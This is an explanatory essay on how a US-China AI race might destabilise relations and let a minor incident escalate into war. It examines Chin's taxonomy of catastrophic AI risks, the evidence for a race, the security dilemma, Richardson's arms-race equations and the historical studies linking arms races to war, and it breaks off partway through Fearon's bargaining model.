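# Geopolitical instability from an AI race: why the trigger of a war is hard to predict

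## What the claim says, and the terms it rests on

An AI race is a competition between states in which each speeds up its development or military adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) because it fears that a rival will get ahead. One worry is that hurried developers may build unsafe AI systems and armies may give those systems too much control. Another is that competition may damage relations between the states so badly that a minor incident, which diplomats would once have settled quickly, leads to war. This could happen even if no AI system malfunctions or is misused.

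Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the danger of such a war "geopolitical risk" and lists it among six catastrophic risks from AI. He adds that it is hard to predict how this danger would lead to harm, because small, unexpected triggers can quickly grow into something much larger.

An invented case shows the whole chain. Two large powers each conclude that whoever leads in AI will soon lead in military strength. One cuts off the other's supply of advanced chips, the other withholds minerals in return, and both double their spending on military AI. Their officers, who used to meet twice a year, stop meeting. Three years later, a coastguard cutter from one country rams a fishing boat from the other in waters both claim, and four fishermen drown. Each government believes the other is testing its resolve before a larger move, so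 one sends warships, the other sends more, and a captain who thinks a missile is coming fires first. AI had no part in the collision or the shot, but without the race the two foreign ministries would have exchanged angry notes and agreed on compensation.

### Risk, hazard, event, consequence

Chin takes his basic terms from international standards. Risk is the effect of uncertainty on an objective, and analysts usually express it in terms of risk sources, potential events, and the consequences and likelihood of those events. A hazard is a potential source of harm. An event is the occurrence of a particular set of circumstances, or a change in them, and a consequence is an outcome of an event that affects someone's objectives. In a factory, a tank of chlorine is a hazard, a leak is an event, and the workers' injuries are its consequence.

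Chin also writes of the "release" of a hazard and of "triggers" without defining either word. A trigger is best understood as the event that turns a hazard into harm, and release as the process by which it does so. In the invented case, the trigger is the collision at sea, and the release is everything that follows, from the first warship to open war.

Chin calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a much higher threshold of 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) A war that killed five million people would meet Chin's definition but probably not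 the higher threshold. Chin's definition is also broader because a breakdown of world order could meet it before any fighting began.

### Seven dimensions

Chin's six risks are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical risk. He describes each of them on seven dimensions, and writes "variable" where a dimension has no special bearing on the risk. CBRN weapons and geopolitical risk have no value in common:

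| Dimension | What it records | CBRN weapons | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to do harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the harm comes from an AI system's capability or from its failure | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI systems or both bring it about | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes the harm, or several do by interacting | Single-agent | Variable |
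| Linearity | Whether causes lead to effects step by step, or through feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity or spills over to others | Internalised | Externalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is a first effect or an unintended consequence of one | First-order | Second-order |

Some of these values are open to dispute. A race needs at least two runners, so "multi-agent" seems to suit geopolitical risk better than "variable". "Unintentional" fits a war that nobody wanted, but not one that a government starts on purpose to keep a rival from getting AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count that kind of war among the catastrophic risks of a race. For weapons, Chin marks the reach of an engineered pandemic as internalised, though it would kill mostly people with no connection to the attacker or the software.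 He lists the subjectivity of the dimensions among the limits of his paper, and the values are better read as rough descriptions than as measurements.

Geopolitical risk is the only one of the six that Chin classes as second-order. In his example, mass unemployment caused by automation is a first-order effect, and the political instability that follows in response is a second-order one. He distinguishes the order of an effect, meaning how many steps lie between the AI and the harm, from two related ideas. "Non-linear" describes a causal path in which feedback or cascades keep the size of the cause from determining the size of the effect; here he draws on Charles Perrow's theory of accidents in complex systems. "Externalised" describes who suffers the harm.

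His other risks help to distinguish the three labels. He offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. One very large sell order, and the selling by high-speed trading algorithms that followed it, drove US share indices down, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, before they rose again, all in less than half an hour. The path was non-linear, but much of the harm came directly from what the algorithms did. (Chin's summary table lists gradual loss of control as first-order, though his text describes its order as variable.) Carbon emissions from data centres are externalised, since people far outside the AI industry bear the damage, but the path is short and linear, because more computing uses more electricity from carbon-intensive sources, which causes more warming. All three labels apply to war after an AI race, because small causes can have huge effects,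 bystander countries suffer, and the harm comes from what the race does to relations between states.

Strictly speaking, the war is more than a second-order effect. States race because of what they expect from AI, the race damages relations between them, and the damaged relations make war more likely. Chin's category is "second-order (or more)", so it covers the war either way.

*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022), which Chin cites on this dimension, starts counting from a different point than Chin does. It was written for companies and regulators who must assess a proposed system. Its first-order risks arise from choices in the system's conception, design and implementation, and relate to the ways the system can fail. Its second-order risks arise when the consequences of those choices interact with the world. For a self-driving car, poor accuracy is a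 first-order problem, and running over a pedestrian the car fails to recognise is a second-order harm. Tan and colleagues class environmental damage as second-order, whereas Chin classes it as first-order. They also allow assessors to rule out a second-order risk if the system is not vulnerable to the associated first-order one. An assessor who applied that rule to a well-built, well-behaved model would find no reason to keep war on the list. The analyst would consider the geopolitical pathway only if they started, as Chin does, from the effects of AI on the world at large.

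### The pathway to war beside the pathway to a bioweapon

For each risk, Chin maps a route from hazard to harm. In the biological case, the hazard is a biological design tool, which is AI software for work in biology. A developer builds and deploys the tool. A malicious actor then uses it to help design a dangerous agent, produces and releases the agent, and people fall ill and die. Society can intervene early, by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by limiting the pandemic. Chin's precedent is the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and the skill to grow, dry and store the spores. Modern AI had no role in the attack, but the worry is that it will let people with less skill do the same.

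In Chin's geopolitical case, an AI race heightens tension between states, and the tension results in a catastrophic war. The hazard is a destabilised geopolitical environment, and the consequence is international conflict and wars. Chin does not specify the triggering event, writing only that it could be any event.

Unlike the biological pathway, the geopolitical one has no malicious actor and no product that someone could withdraw from the market. The biological event is specific (someone releases an agent), so investigators know what to look for, while the geopolitical event is practically unspecified. The sensible reading of Chin's phrase is that no particular kind of event is necessary to start a war; it cannot mean that every event would start one. A collision would do, and so might a cyber attack, an assassination or a misread exercise. The points of intervention also shift away from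 AI developers and towards relations between governments.

Chin's paper also names increased international conflict as a possible consequence of AI-enabled cyber attacks, a risk he classes as first-order. The classification of a war therefore depends on how it starts. A war that began with an AI-enabled attack would be classed differently from the war in the invented case, even if the two were alike after the first day. Chin accepts that such boundaries blur in practice. He imagines an AI race that ends with an authoritarian regime using AI to attack an autonomous weapons system, with several of his risks occurring at once.

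Chin draws a parallel with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each sought global supremacy for its own political and economic model. They never fought each other directly, but proxy wars followed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and elsewhere. Chin writes that those wars often had local and regional roots, and that the superpowers' contest made them much larger and more intense, which he describes as a second-order effect. He thinks some countries have now turned from an ideological race to an AI race, and he quotes David Sacks, the White House's "AI and Crypto Czar", as saying that "the United States must win the AI race".

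The Cold War parallel supports part of the pathway, because it shows that a global rivalry can worsen wars that begin for other reasons. It is much weaker evidence that a rivalry will turn a small incident into a war between the rivals, since the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other.

Chin acknowledges that the exercise can prove little. Each pathway represents one scenario, and other plausible ones may exist. He assigns no probability or severity to any of the six risks. For the step from race to tension, he cites two works and presents no data of his own. He states a hypothesis clearly, but the evidence for each link has to come from elsewhere.

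### Three meanings of "hard to predict"

Chin's remark about prediction combines kinds of uncertainty that are worth separating. An observer may not know which event will set off a war, or may know roughly which event to expect but not when. Or everyone may have seen the event, but nobody can tell how far it will escalate. Chin's wording covers the choice of trigger ("unexpected") and the escalation ("rapidly escalate into larger events"), but not the timing.

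In the invented case, an attentive diplomat might well have guessed that trouble would start in the disputed waters, but could not have named the month. On the evening after the collision, the diplomat could not have known whether it would end in compensation or in a naval battle. Being able to predict one of these things does not make the others predictable, and each prediction helps with different decisions. A government that can guess the type of incident can write rules for ships that meet at sea, while one that can guess only the likely timing can keep its crisis staff on duty that week. A government that can foresee neither can still prepare to stop an incident from growing.

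The danger may still be predictable even if the trigger is not, just as people can know that a slope is ready to slide without knowing which skier will set it off. But a warning that some event may someday start a war of some size is compatible with any length of peace, so no observation could count against it. A testable claim would need a more specific prediction, for instance that incidents between racing states escalate more often than similar incidents between states that are not racing. Chin's paper contains no test of that kind.

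### Where the idea comes from

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the avalanche comparison before Chin's paper did. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they used it to argue against the habit of sorting all AI risks into accidents and misuse. They wrote that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, where one engineer was careless or one user malicious. They argued that the level of risk would often hardly change if that one person behaved differently, and that it may then be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the avalanche. They called this a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology shapes the environment and the incentives in which people decide.

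The claim's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Their timetables interlocked, so general staffs had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent reading, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran exactly as their builders intended. Historians and political scientists still argue over how much the railways mattered.

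Their example from AI is close to Chin's pathway. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helps one state track missiles and submarines that used to be safe from discovery, the other state, even a purely defensive one, has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses its forces. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold that AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war, even if no AI system were used in the fighting. The instability in their example comes from a capability that AI provides, whereas in Chin's pathway it comes from the competition to develop AI and could occur even if the capability never arrived.

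Schim van der Loeff and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, called the AI race itself a systemic risk, arising from AI's interaction with world politics and an inadequately governed market. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrowed the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. It means something that may not destroy humanity's prospects by itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely; war between great powers is the usual example. They argued that alarm in one part of the world at a shift of technological power to another could become a risk factor if it feeds a growing sense that an AI arms race is on. On this argument, the actual size of a rival's lead hardly matters as long as governments fear it. They thought it conceivable that an "AI cold war dynamic" would raise the chances of armed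 conflict in the coming decades.

The best-known treatment of the race, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), lists it as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organisational failures and rogue AIs. The paper labels its cause "environmental/structural" but, unlike Chin, attributes the harm mainly to the AI systems themselves. Competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe AI systems or to cede control to them, and in automated warfare an accident may spiral before a human can step in. Safer AI systems would remove much of that danger but would do little for the two powers in the invented case, whose systems all worked. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) is closer to Chin. Its taxonomy of political risks from AI opens with "Geopolitical Pressures", which covers how AI can destabilise the international system, and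 the first entry in that category is an AI arms race.

### Is it an AI risk at all?

A sceptic can accept every step so far and still object to calling the war an AI risk, because a war in which a coastguard cutter, a destroyer and a missile do all the damage looks like an ordinary one. Major classifications give this objection some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks from general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and defines the last as risks from widespread deployment across society and the economy. A war that grows out of a race to develop AI involves no misuse or malfunction and could come before deployment was wide, so it fits these categories poorly, though the report calls them non-exhaustive.

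The risk fits better in the class of structural risks that Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) sets aside. These risks arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and nobody could have prevented them simply by changing one person's conduct or one system's alignment or safety controls. When the harm is war, this definition holds for the level of danger but can fail for a single incident. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine off Cuba in October 1962, under depth charges from American warships and out of radio contact. The captain and the political officer had agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. Arkhipov prevented the launch, but he could not change the situation that had put nuclear torpedoes and depth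 charges in the same stretch of water, and on another day another crew would have faced the same choice without him.

The most helpful reply to the sceptic concedes that the immediate cause of a war after an AI race may have nothing to do with AI. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, has a category for such harms, "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI". The post also advises readers to treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, because a fixed list of structural risks would have vague boundaries. It suggests asking how much the structural causes contribute to a given harm.

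That replaces a dispute about labels with a question that can be answered, at least in principle, which is how much the race raises the probability of a war between these states. If it raises it a lot, the race is a cause worth acting on, however the war is classified. But states that were rivals long before anyone built a large AI model might fight over the same waters anyway, and if the race adds very little to that risk, calling the war an AI risk would mislead people about where to direct their efforts. Chin assigns no probabilities, so his paper cannot answer the question.

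A narrower objection is that instability may not fit the word "hazard". In the CBRN and cyber pathways, the hazard is a capability with good uses as well as bad ones; a model with biological knowledge can help medical researchers. A destabilised world has no good use. Chin notes this contrast and concedes that it is less straightforward here to say what the hazard is and what the event is. A critic could add that Chin classifies instability as a source of harm when it is itself a harm. Bad relations do harm before any war starts, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention weaker international coordination and resources diverted from other pressing problems.

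A hazard is a potential source of harm, and it doesn't have to be neutral. It may be useful, useless or already unpleasant. A cracked dam is a hazard to the valley below, although nobody wants the cracks. Chin treats model capabilities as hazards, where applicable, because they are dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad purposes. That explains his choice in those cases but doesn't make dual use a condition of being a hazard. Environmental damage, like geopolitical risk, fits the scheme badly. It builds up continuously, so Chin finds no single event that triggers it.

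An analyst could just as well call the race the hazard, the collapse of relations the event and the war the consequence. The definitions allow this, and Chin admits that distinguishing hazards from other risk sources involves some subjectivity. These labels would at least supply the missing event, but they would not make the danger easier to measure. A developer can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, but Chin names no comparable test for how far relations between two states have deteriorated.

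## Whether states are racing on AI, and how competition raises suspicion

There is ample evidence that the American government fears falling behind China in AI and is speeding up its own efforts. The evidence from China is thinner, and several researchers doubt that the Chinese government is running the race American officials describe.

### The evidence from Washington

American worry goes back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a US government commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that the country was not prepared and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. In October 2022 the US introduced export controls that restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*,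 some of President Biden's advisers came to believe that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance, and they treated chips as the way to slow China down.

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence behind the proposal very thin. The White House still described AI as a race in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI and compares it with the race to the Moon.

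The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, turned this into instructions in three memoranda on 9 January 2026. It used them to set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and to demand wider access to data and more computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The main memorandum (Department of War, 2026) is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" and includes the line "This transformation is a race", quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, also wanted reports at least monthly on how fast the projects were putting AI into service, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He held that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those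 of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite pursue the goals people intend.

In September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI with the words "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same week that rushing AI rules into law would lose the race to China.

Slogans like these are weak evidence of a race, since a politician who dislikes regulation has reason to talk about China whatever China does. The chip controls and the Pentagon's memoranda are stronger evidence, because the controls cost American firms sales and the memoranda commit the armed forces to fielding systems sooner than they otherwise would.

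### Racing for what?

American officials use the word "race" for at least three contests: to build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models; to make the best military use of AI; and to gain the most from it economically.

The right chip export policy depends on what the United States is racing for. An official who wants the country to reach AGI first should keep advanced chips out of China. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, instead said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and he preferred Chinese AI on American chips to a China that learned to make its own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They conclude that the US government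 has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. But it may have been racing for markets, which selling the chips would help it win.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic contest over AI to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. A country that leads in one AI contest may not lead in another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, imagines an American model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while Chinese systems run in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He proposes asking what a particular lead would let one country do to the other, how long the lead would last, and whether the other country could counter it.

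The three contests also differ in how much they threaten peace. Military adoption alarms a rival directly, because generals must plan against whatever the other side deploys. A contest for customers is closer to an ordinary trade quarrel, although a richer economy can pay for a larger army. A race for frontier models looks more or less threatening to governments depending on what they expect the models to do.

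### The sceptics

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, likens the contest between the United States and China to the nuclear arms race. Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that "arms race" is the wrong term because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon.

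Scharre also applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more states of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, normal; in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Including private investment would make the figure much larger, but most of that money does not go into weapons. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition", won by the military organisation that learns to use the technology.

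In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the year before. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the request included $54.6 billion for a single office for autonomous warfare, which had received $225.9 million the year before. The office's share is about 3.6 per cent of the total request, though spending on drones is not the same as spending on AI. Most of the office's money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calls relying on it a bet.

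If Congress agreed to all of it, American growth would easily exceed Wallace's threshold. His definition would still require a similar surge in China, with rivalry causing both. The official acting as the Pentagon's comptroller told reporters that drones were reshaping the battlefield (DefenseScoop, 2026), but an army could reach that conclusion without considering China. Scharre's argument from the size of the budget is therefore weaker than it was in 2021, but his objection to the term still has force.

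Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes the idea that China is racing to AGI. Writing with the researcher Kristy Loke in The Wire China, he pointed out that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of their influential advisers doubted it was near. He and Loke found that the government wanted ordinary firms to use AI, to help move the economy away from low-cost exports, and they found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They wrote that the race to AGI is between American companies.

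In the Transformer article, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors adds that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does mention exploring paths to general AI, but cautiously.

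Much of this criticism concerns who gains from talk of a race. The article recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. Such interests are a good reason to check the claims, but they do not make the claims false, and the article accepts that some people who make them are sincere.

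Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, reach a similar conclusion that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they add that China is not talking or behaving as if it were racing, "at any rate in public". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that scholars must infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules because its internal deliberations are opaque. A secret programme, if one existed, might leave few traces in these sources.

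These sceptics are also less independent of one another than the number of their publications suggests. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two of the three had already concluded in their own 2025 paper that there was no current race to AGI. Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns AGI and has little bearing on the Chinese armed forces. Some facts fit either view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China investment of 1 trillion yuan and a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States. The investment could fund ordinary adoption of AI as well as a race, and the travel advice shows suspicion, which doesn't require a race.

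Arbel and Tokson argue that "race" is the wrong metaphor for competition in AI, which has no finish line because knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to keep a lead. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge that are hard to copy. If they are right, countries gain less from racing than its supporters hope. But governments act on what they expect to gain, so they could still start a race by overestimating the benefits.

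Nobody has shown that the American and Chinese governments are both racing to build AGI. The American government is speeding up military adoption of AI and gives rivalry as a reason. China is pushing hard to spread AI through its economy, mostly for reasons other than rivalry.

### How a mistaken belief can produce a real race

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, because talk of a race can do damage even when no state is racing. Suppose Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is racing to AGI. It cuts off chip exports to China and spends more on military AI. Beijing, which had been focused on using AI in factories, concludes that the United States wants to hold China back, so it funds its own chips, tells its engineers to stop travelling and makes some of its research secret. American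 analysts then report that China is growing secretive and spending heavily, which Washington can take as evidence for a belief that was wrong when it formed it.

Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", one that comes true because people act on it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. The evidence that this is happening is mostly anecdotal. When the AI Action Plan came out, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a cycle that could escalate as far as the Taiwan Strait.

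International relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma. In Robert Jervis's standard account from 1978, many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. This can happen even if neither side wants a war or an advantage. Scharre reports that fears of French work on poison gas helped push Germany to develop chemical weapons in the First World War. Both armies suffered from gas, and neither gained much by it.

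Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when a rival cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. The second condition applies to AI. Satellites can identify a missile silo, but they cannot show whether the chips in a data centre are training a medical model or a cyber weapon. The purpose of a chip ban is also open to interpretation. An American official may see it as a way to keep dangerous tools from a rival army, while a Chinese official may see it as a plan to keep China poor.

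The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, argues that making a rival less secure is not harmful in itself, since it may deter the rival from attacking. It does harm when the rival reacts and both states end up no safer than before, or worse off. Even a government that foresees this reaction is sometimes right to arm.

Alex Capri, a lecturer in Singapore quoted by CBS News, applies the prisoner's dilemma to the two countries. Both would be safer with restraint, he writes, but each accelerates so as not to fall victim to the other. This resembles the security dilemma, but the two differ in a way that matters for policy. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, proof of the rival's restraint wouldn't help, because each side would still race for the chance to win outright. In the security dilemma as Jervis mostly described it, such proof would help, because each side would gladly hold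 back if it could be sure of the other. Which dilemma fits AI depends on how much a government thinks a lead is worth. A government faces a prisoner's dilemma if it expects the winner of the AGI race to dominate the world.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the spiral down as two equations:

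dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much cost and weariness slow each state's buildup, an effect that grows with its own arms. The terms g and h represent grievances and ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no arms.

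Both levels stop changing when x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If ab is greater than kl, drag outweighs reaction and the two states settle at those levels. If kl is greater and both have grievances, each increase provokes a bigger one and the levels keep rising without limit.

Take two identical states with a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, so that only the strength of reaction, k = l, is left to vary. The equilibrium is then 1/(1 − k). The table starts both states at zero and counts time in years:

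| Strength of reaction (k) | Equilibrium | Level after 5 years | Level after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| 1 | None | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.05 | None | 5.7 | 34.4 |

Raising k from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the final level of arms, and raising it to 1 removes the limit altogether. Two governments that react slightly more strongly to each other can therefore end up with far more arms. This would be hard to detect in the early years. After five years, the pair whose arms will level off at 20 is at 4.4, and the pair that will never stop is at 5.7, a difference that a rough estimate of military spending could miss.

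The condition depends on the product of k and l, which matters for the dispute about China. If a, b, g and h stay at 1, and the United States reacts strongly (k = 1.5) while China does not react at all (l = 0), China stays at 1 and the United States settles at 2.5, so one state racing alone does not produce a spiral. If China begins to react with a strength of 0.5, the United States settles at 10 and China at 6. Once China's reaction reaches two-thirds, there is no equilibrium. In this model, the sceptics are right to ask whether China is reacting, but a reassuring answer today holds only as long as China's reaction stays weak.

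The equations can also show how a false belief comes true. Suppose two identical states with k = 0.8 are at their equilibrium of 5 each, and one government starts to overestimate the other's arms by 5, believing them to be 10. If it keeps overestimating by the same amount, its own arms rise to about 16 and its rival's to about 14, which is more than the 10 it first imagined.

Richardson said his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. Real governments bargain, bluff and change their minds, which his equations leave out. The model can show arms growing without limit, but it does not represent war, so whether growing arms lead to fighting has to be learned from history.

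### What the letters could stand for in AI

Richardson could test his equations on the defence budgets of the European alliances before 1914. For AI, the nearest equivalent to those budgets is spending on military AI, and even the figure for the Pentagon is an outside estimate. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting". CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* lists other measures, including fielded systems, research spending and business adoption, but warns that an analyst can support any story by choosing among them selectively. Advanced chips are easier to count, but most are used for civilian purposes.

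The reaction terms, k and l, should capture how much more a government does when it learns of a rival's progress. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sacks said the model showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. This reaction to China took the form of looser rules, which no measure of military spending would have picked up.

The drag terms, a and b, plausibly correspond to the price of data centres, shortages of electricity and chips, and public opposition. The last pair, g and h, is the most important for AI. Even without any rivalry between the two states, American companies would build data centres to beat one another, and China would want AI in its factories. Such investment raises x or y without being a reaction to the other state. A foreign analyst who sees only the total may attribute all of it to hostility and advise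 his government to respond in kind.

Copying makes k even harder to measure. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, so a graph would show Chinese capability rising just after American capability, as Richardson's equations predict for frightened rivals. But part of the cause was that OpenAI had shown the method would work. The equations have no term for progress that spreads from one side to the other, so anyone fitting them to AI data would attribute some of that progress to fear. For all these reasons, the model helps in thinking about an AI race but is of little use for forecasting one.

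### Did past arms races end in war?

Wallace asked in 1979 whether disputes between great powers more often turned into war when the two sides had been in an arms race. In the count usually reported from his study, war followed 23 of 28 disputes with an arms race (82 per cent) and 3 of 71 without one (4 per cent).

Paul Diehl challenged Wallace's result in 1983. He objected that Wallace counted each pair of opponents as a separate case, so that three allies at war with two enemies made six cases, and a single world war could supply a large share of the total. He also disputed how Wallace measured arms races. When Diehl used his own measure and counted cases differently, the strong link disappeared. Susan Sample re-examined the question in the 1990s and found that mutual build-ups did make escalation more likely, but mainly before 1945, with little sign of the effect in the nuclear age.

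In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl raised a deeper difficulty. Arms races occur mostly between long-standing rivals, which are also the states most likely to fight, so the rivalry may explain much of the link that Wallace found. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 40 are between rivals and 60 are between other states. Rivals go to war in 40 per cent of their disputes, whether or not they are racing, and other states in 5 per cent. If the only disputes that happen during arms races are 30 of those between rivals, war follows 12 of the 30 disputes with a race (40 per cent) and 7 of the 70 without (10 per cent), even though racing has no effect.

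Governments may also arm because they already expect a war, much as people board up their windows before a hurricane. A build-up between rivals is a warning sign whether it causes war or results from the expectation of one, but stopping it would not necessarily prevent the war.

Wallace studied which existing disputes grew into wars, not whether arms races cause disputes. This focus suits the pathway that Chin describes, because whether a collision at sea ends in compensation or in a naval battle is the same question.

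The historical record is a poor guide to AI in other respects. The disputes Wallace studied took place between 1816 and 1965, mostly before nuclear weapons, and between states whose arms an analyst could count. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Sample's finding suggests that this may matter more than the build-up does. No past case involved a technology that private companies developed mainly for civilian customers. The two countries were also quarrelling over Taiwan long before either government cared about AI, so a war between them would not by itself show that the AI race contributed to it. Showing that would require a comparison within the same rivalry, such as how Washington and Beijing handled similar incidents at sea or in the air before and after the 2022 chip controls.

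## Fear of being overtaken as a motive for attack

War kills people and destroys wealth, so even two governments that fear each other would be better off reaching the eventual settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops states from agreeing to that settlement in advance. His answers also help explain how an AI race could lead one state to attack another.

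### Why there should be a bargain

Fearon imagines two states with $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each state on average, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war.

In the general version, the disputed issue is a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of a territory that state A controls. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states cA and cB. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both prefer any division between p − cA and p + cB to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and it widens as the costs of war rise. If A grows stronger, the range moves in A's favour but doesn't shrink, so even a large lead in AI does not by itself rule out a bargain.

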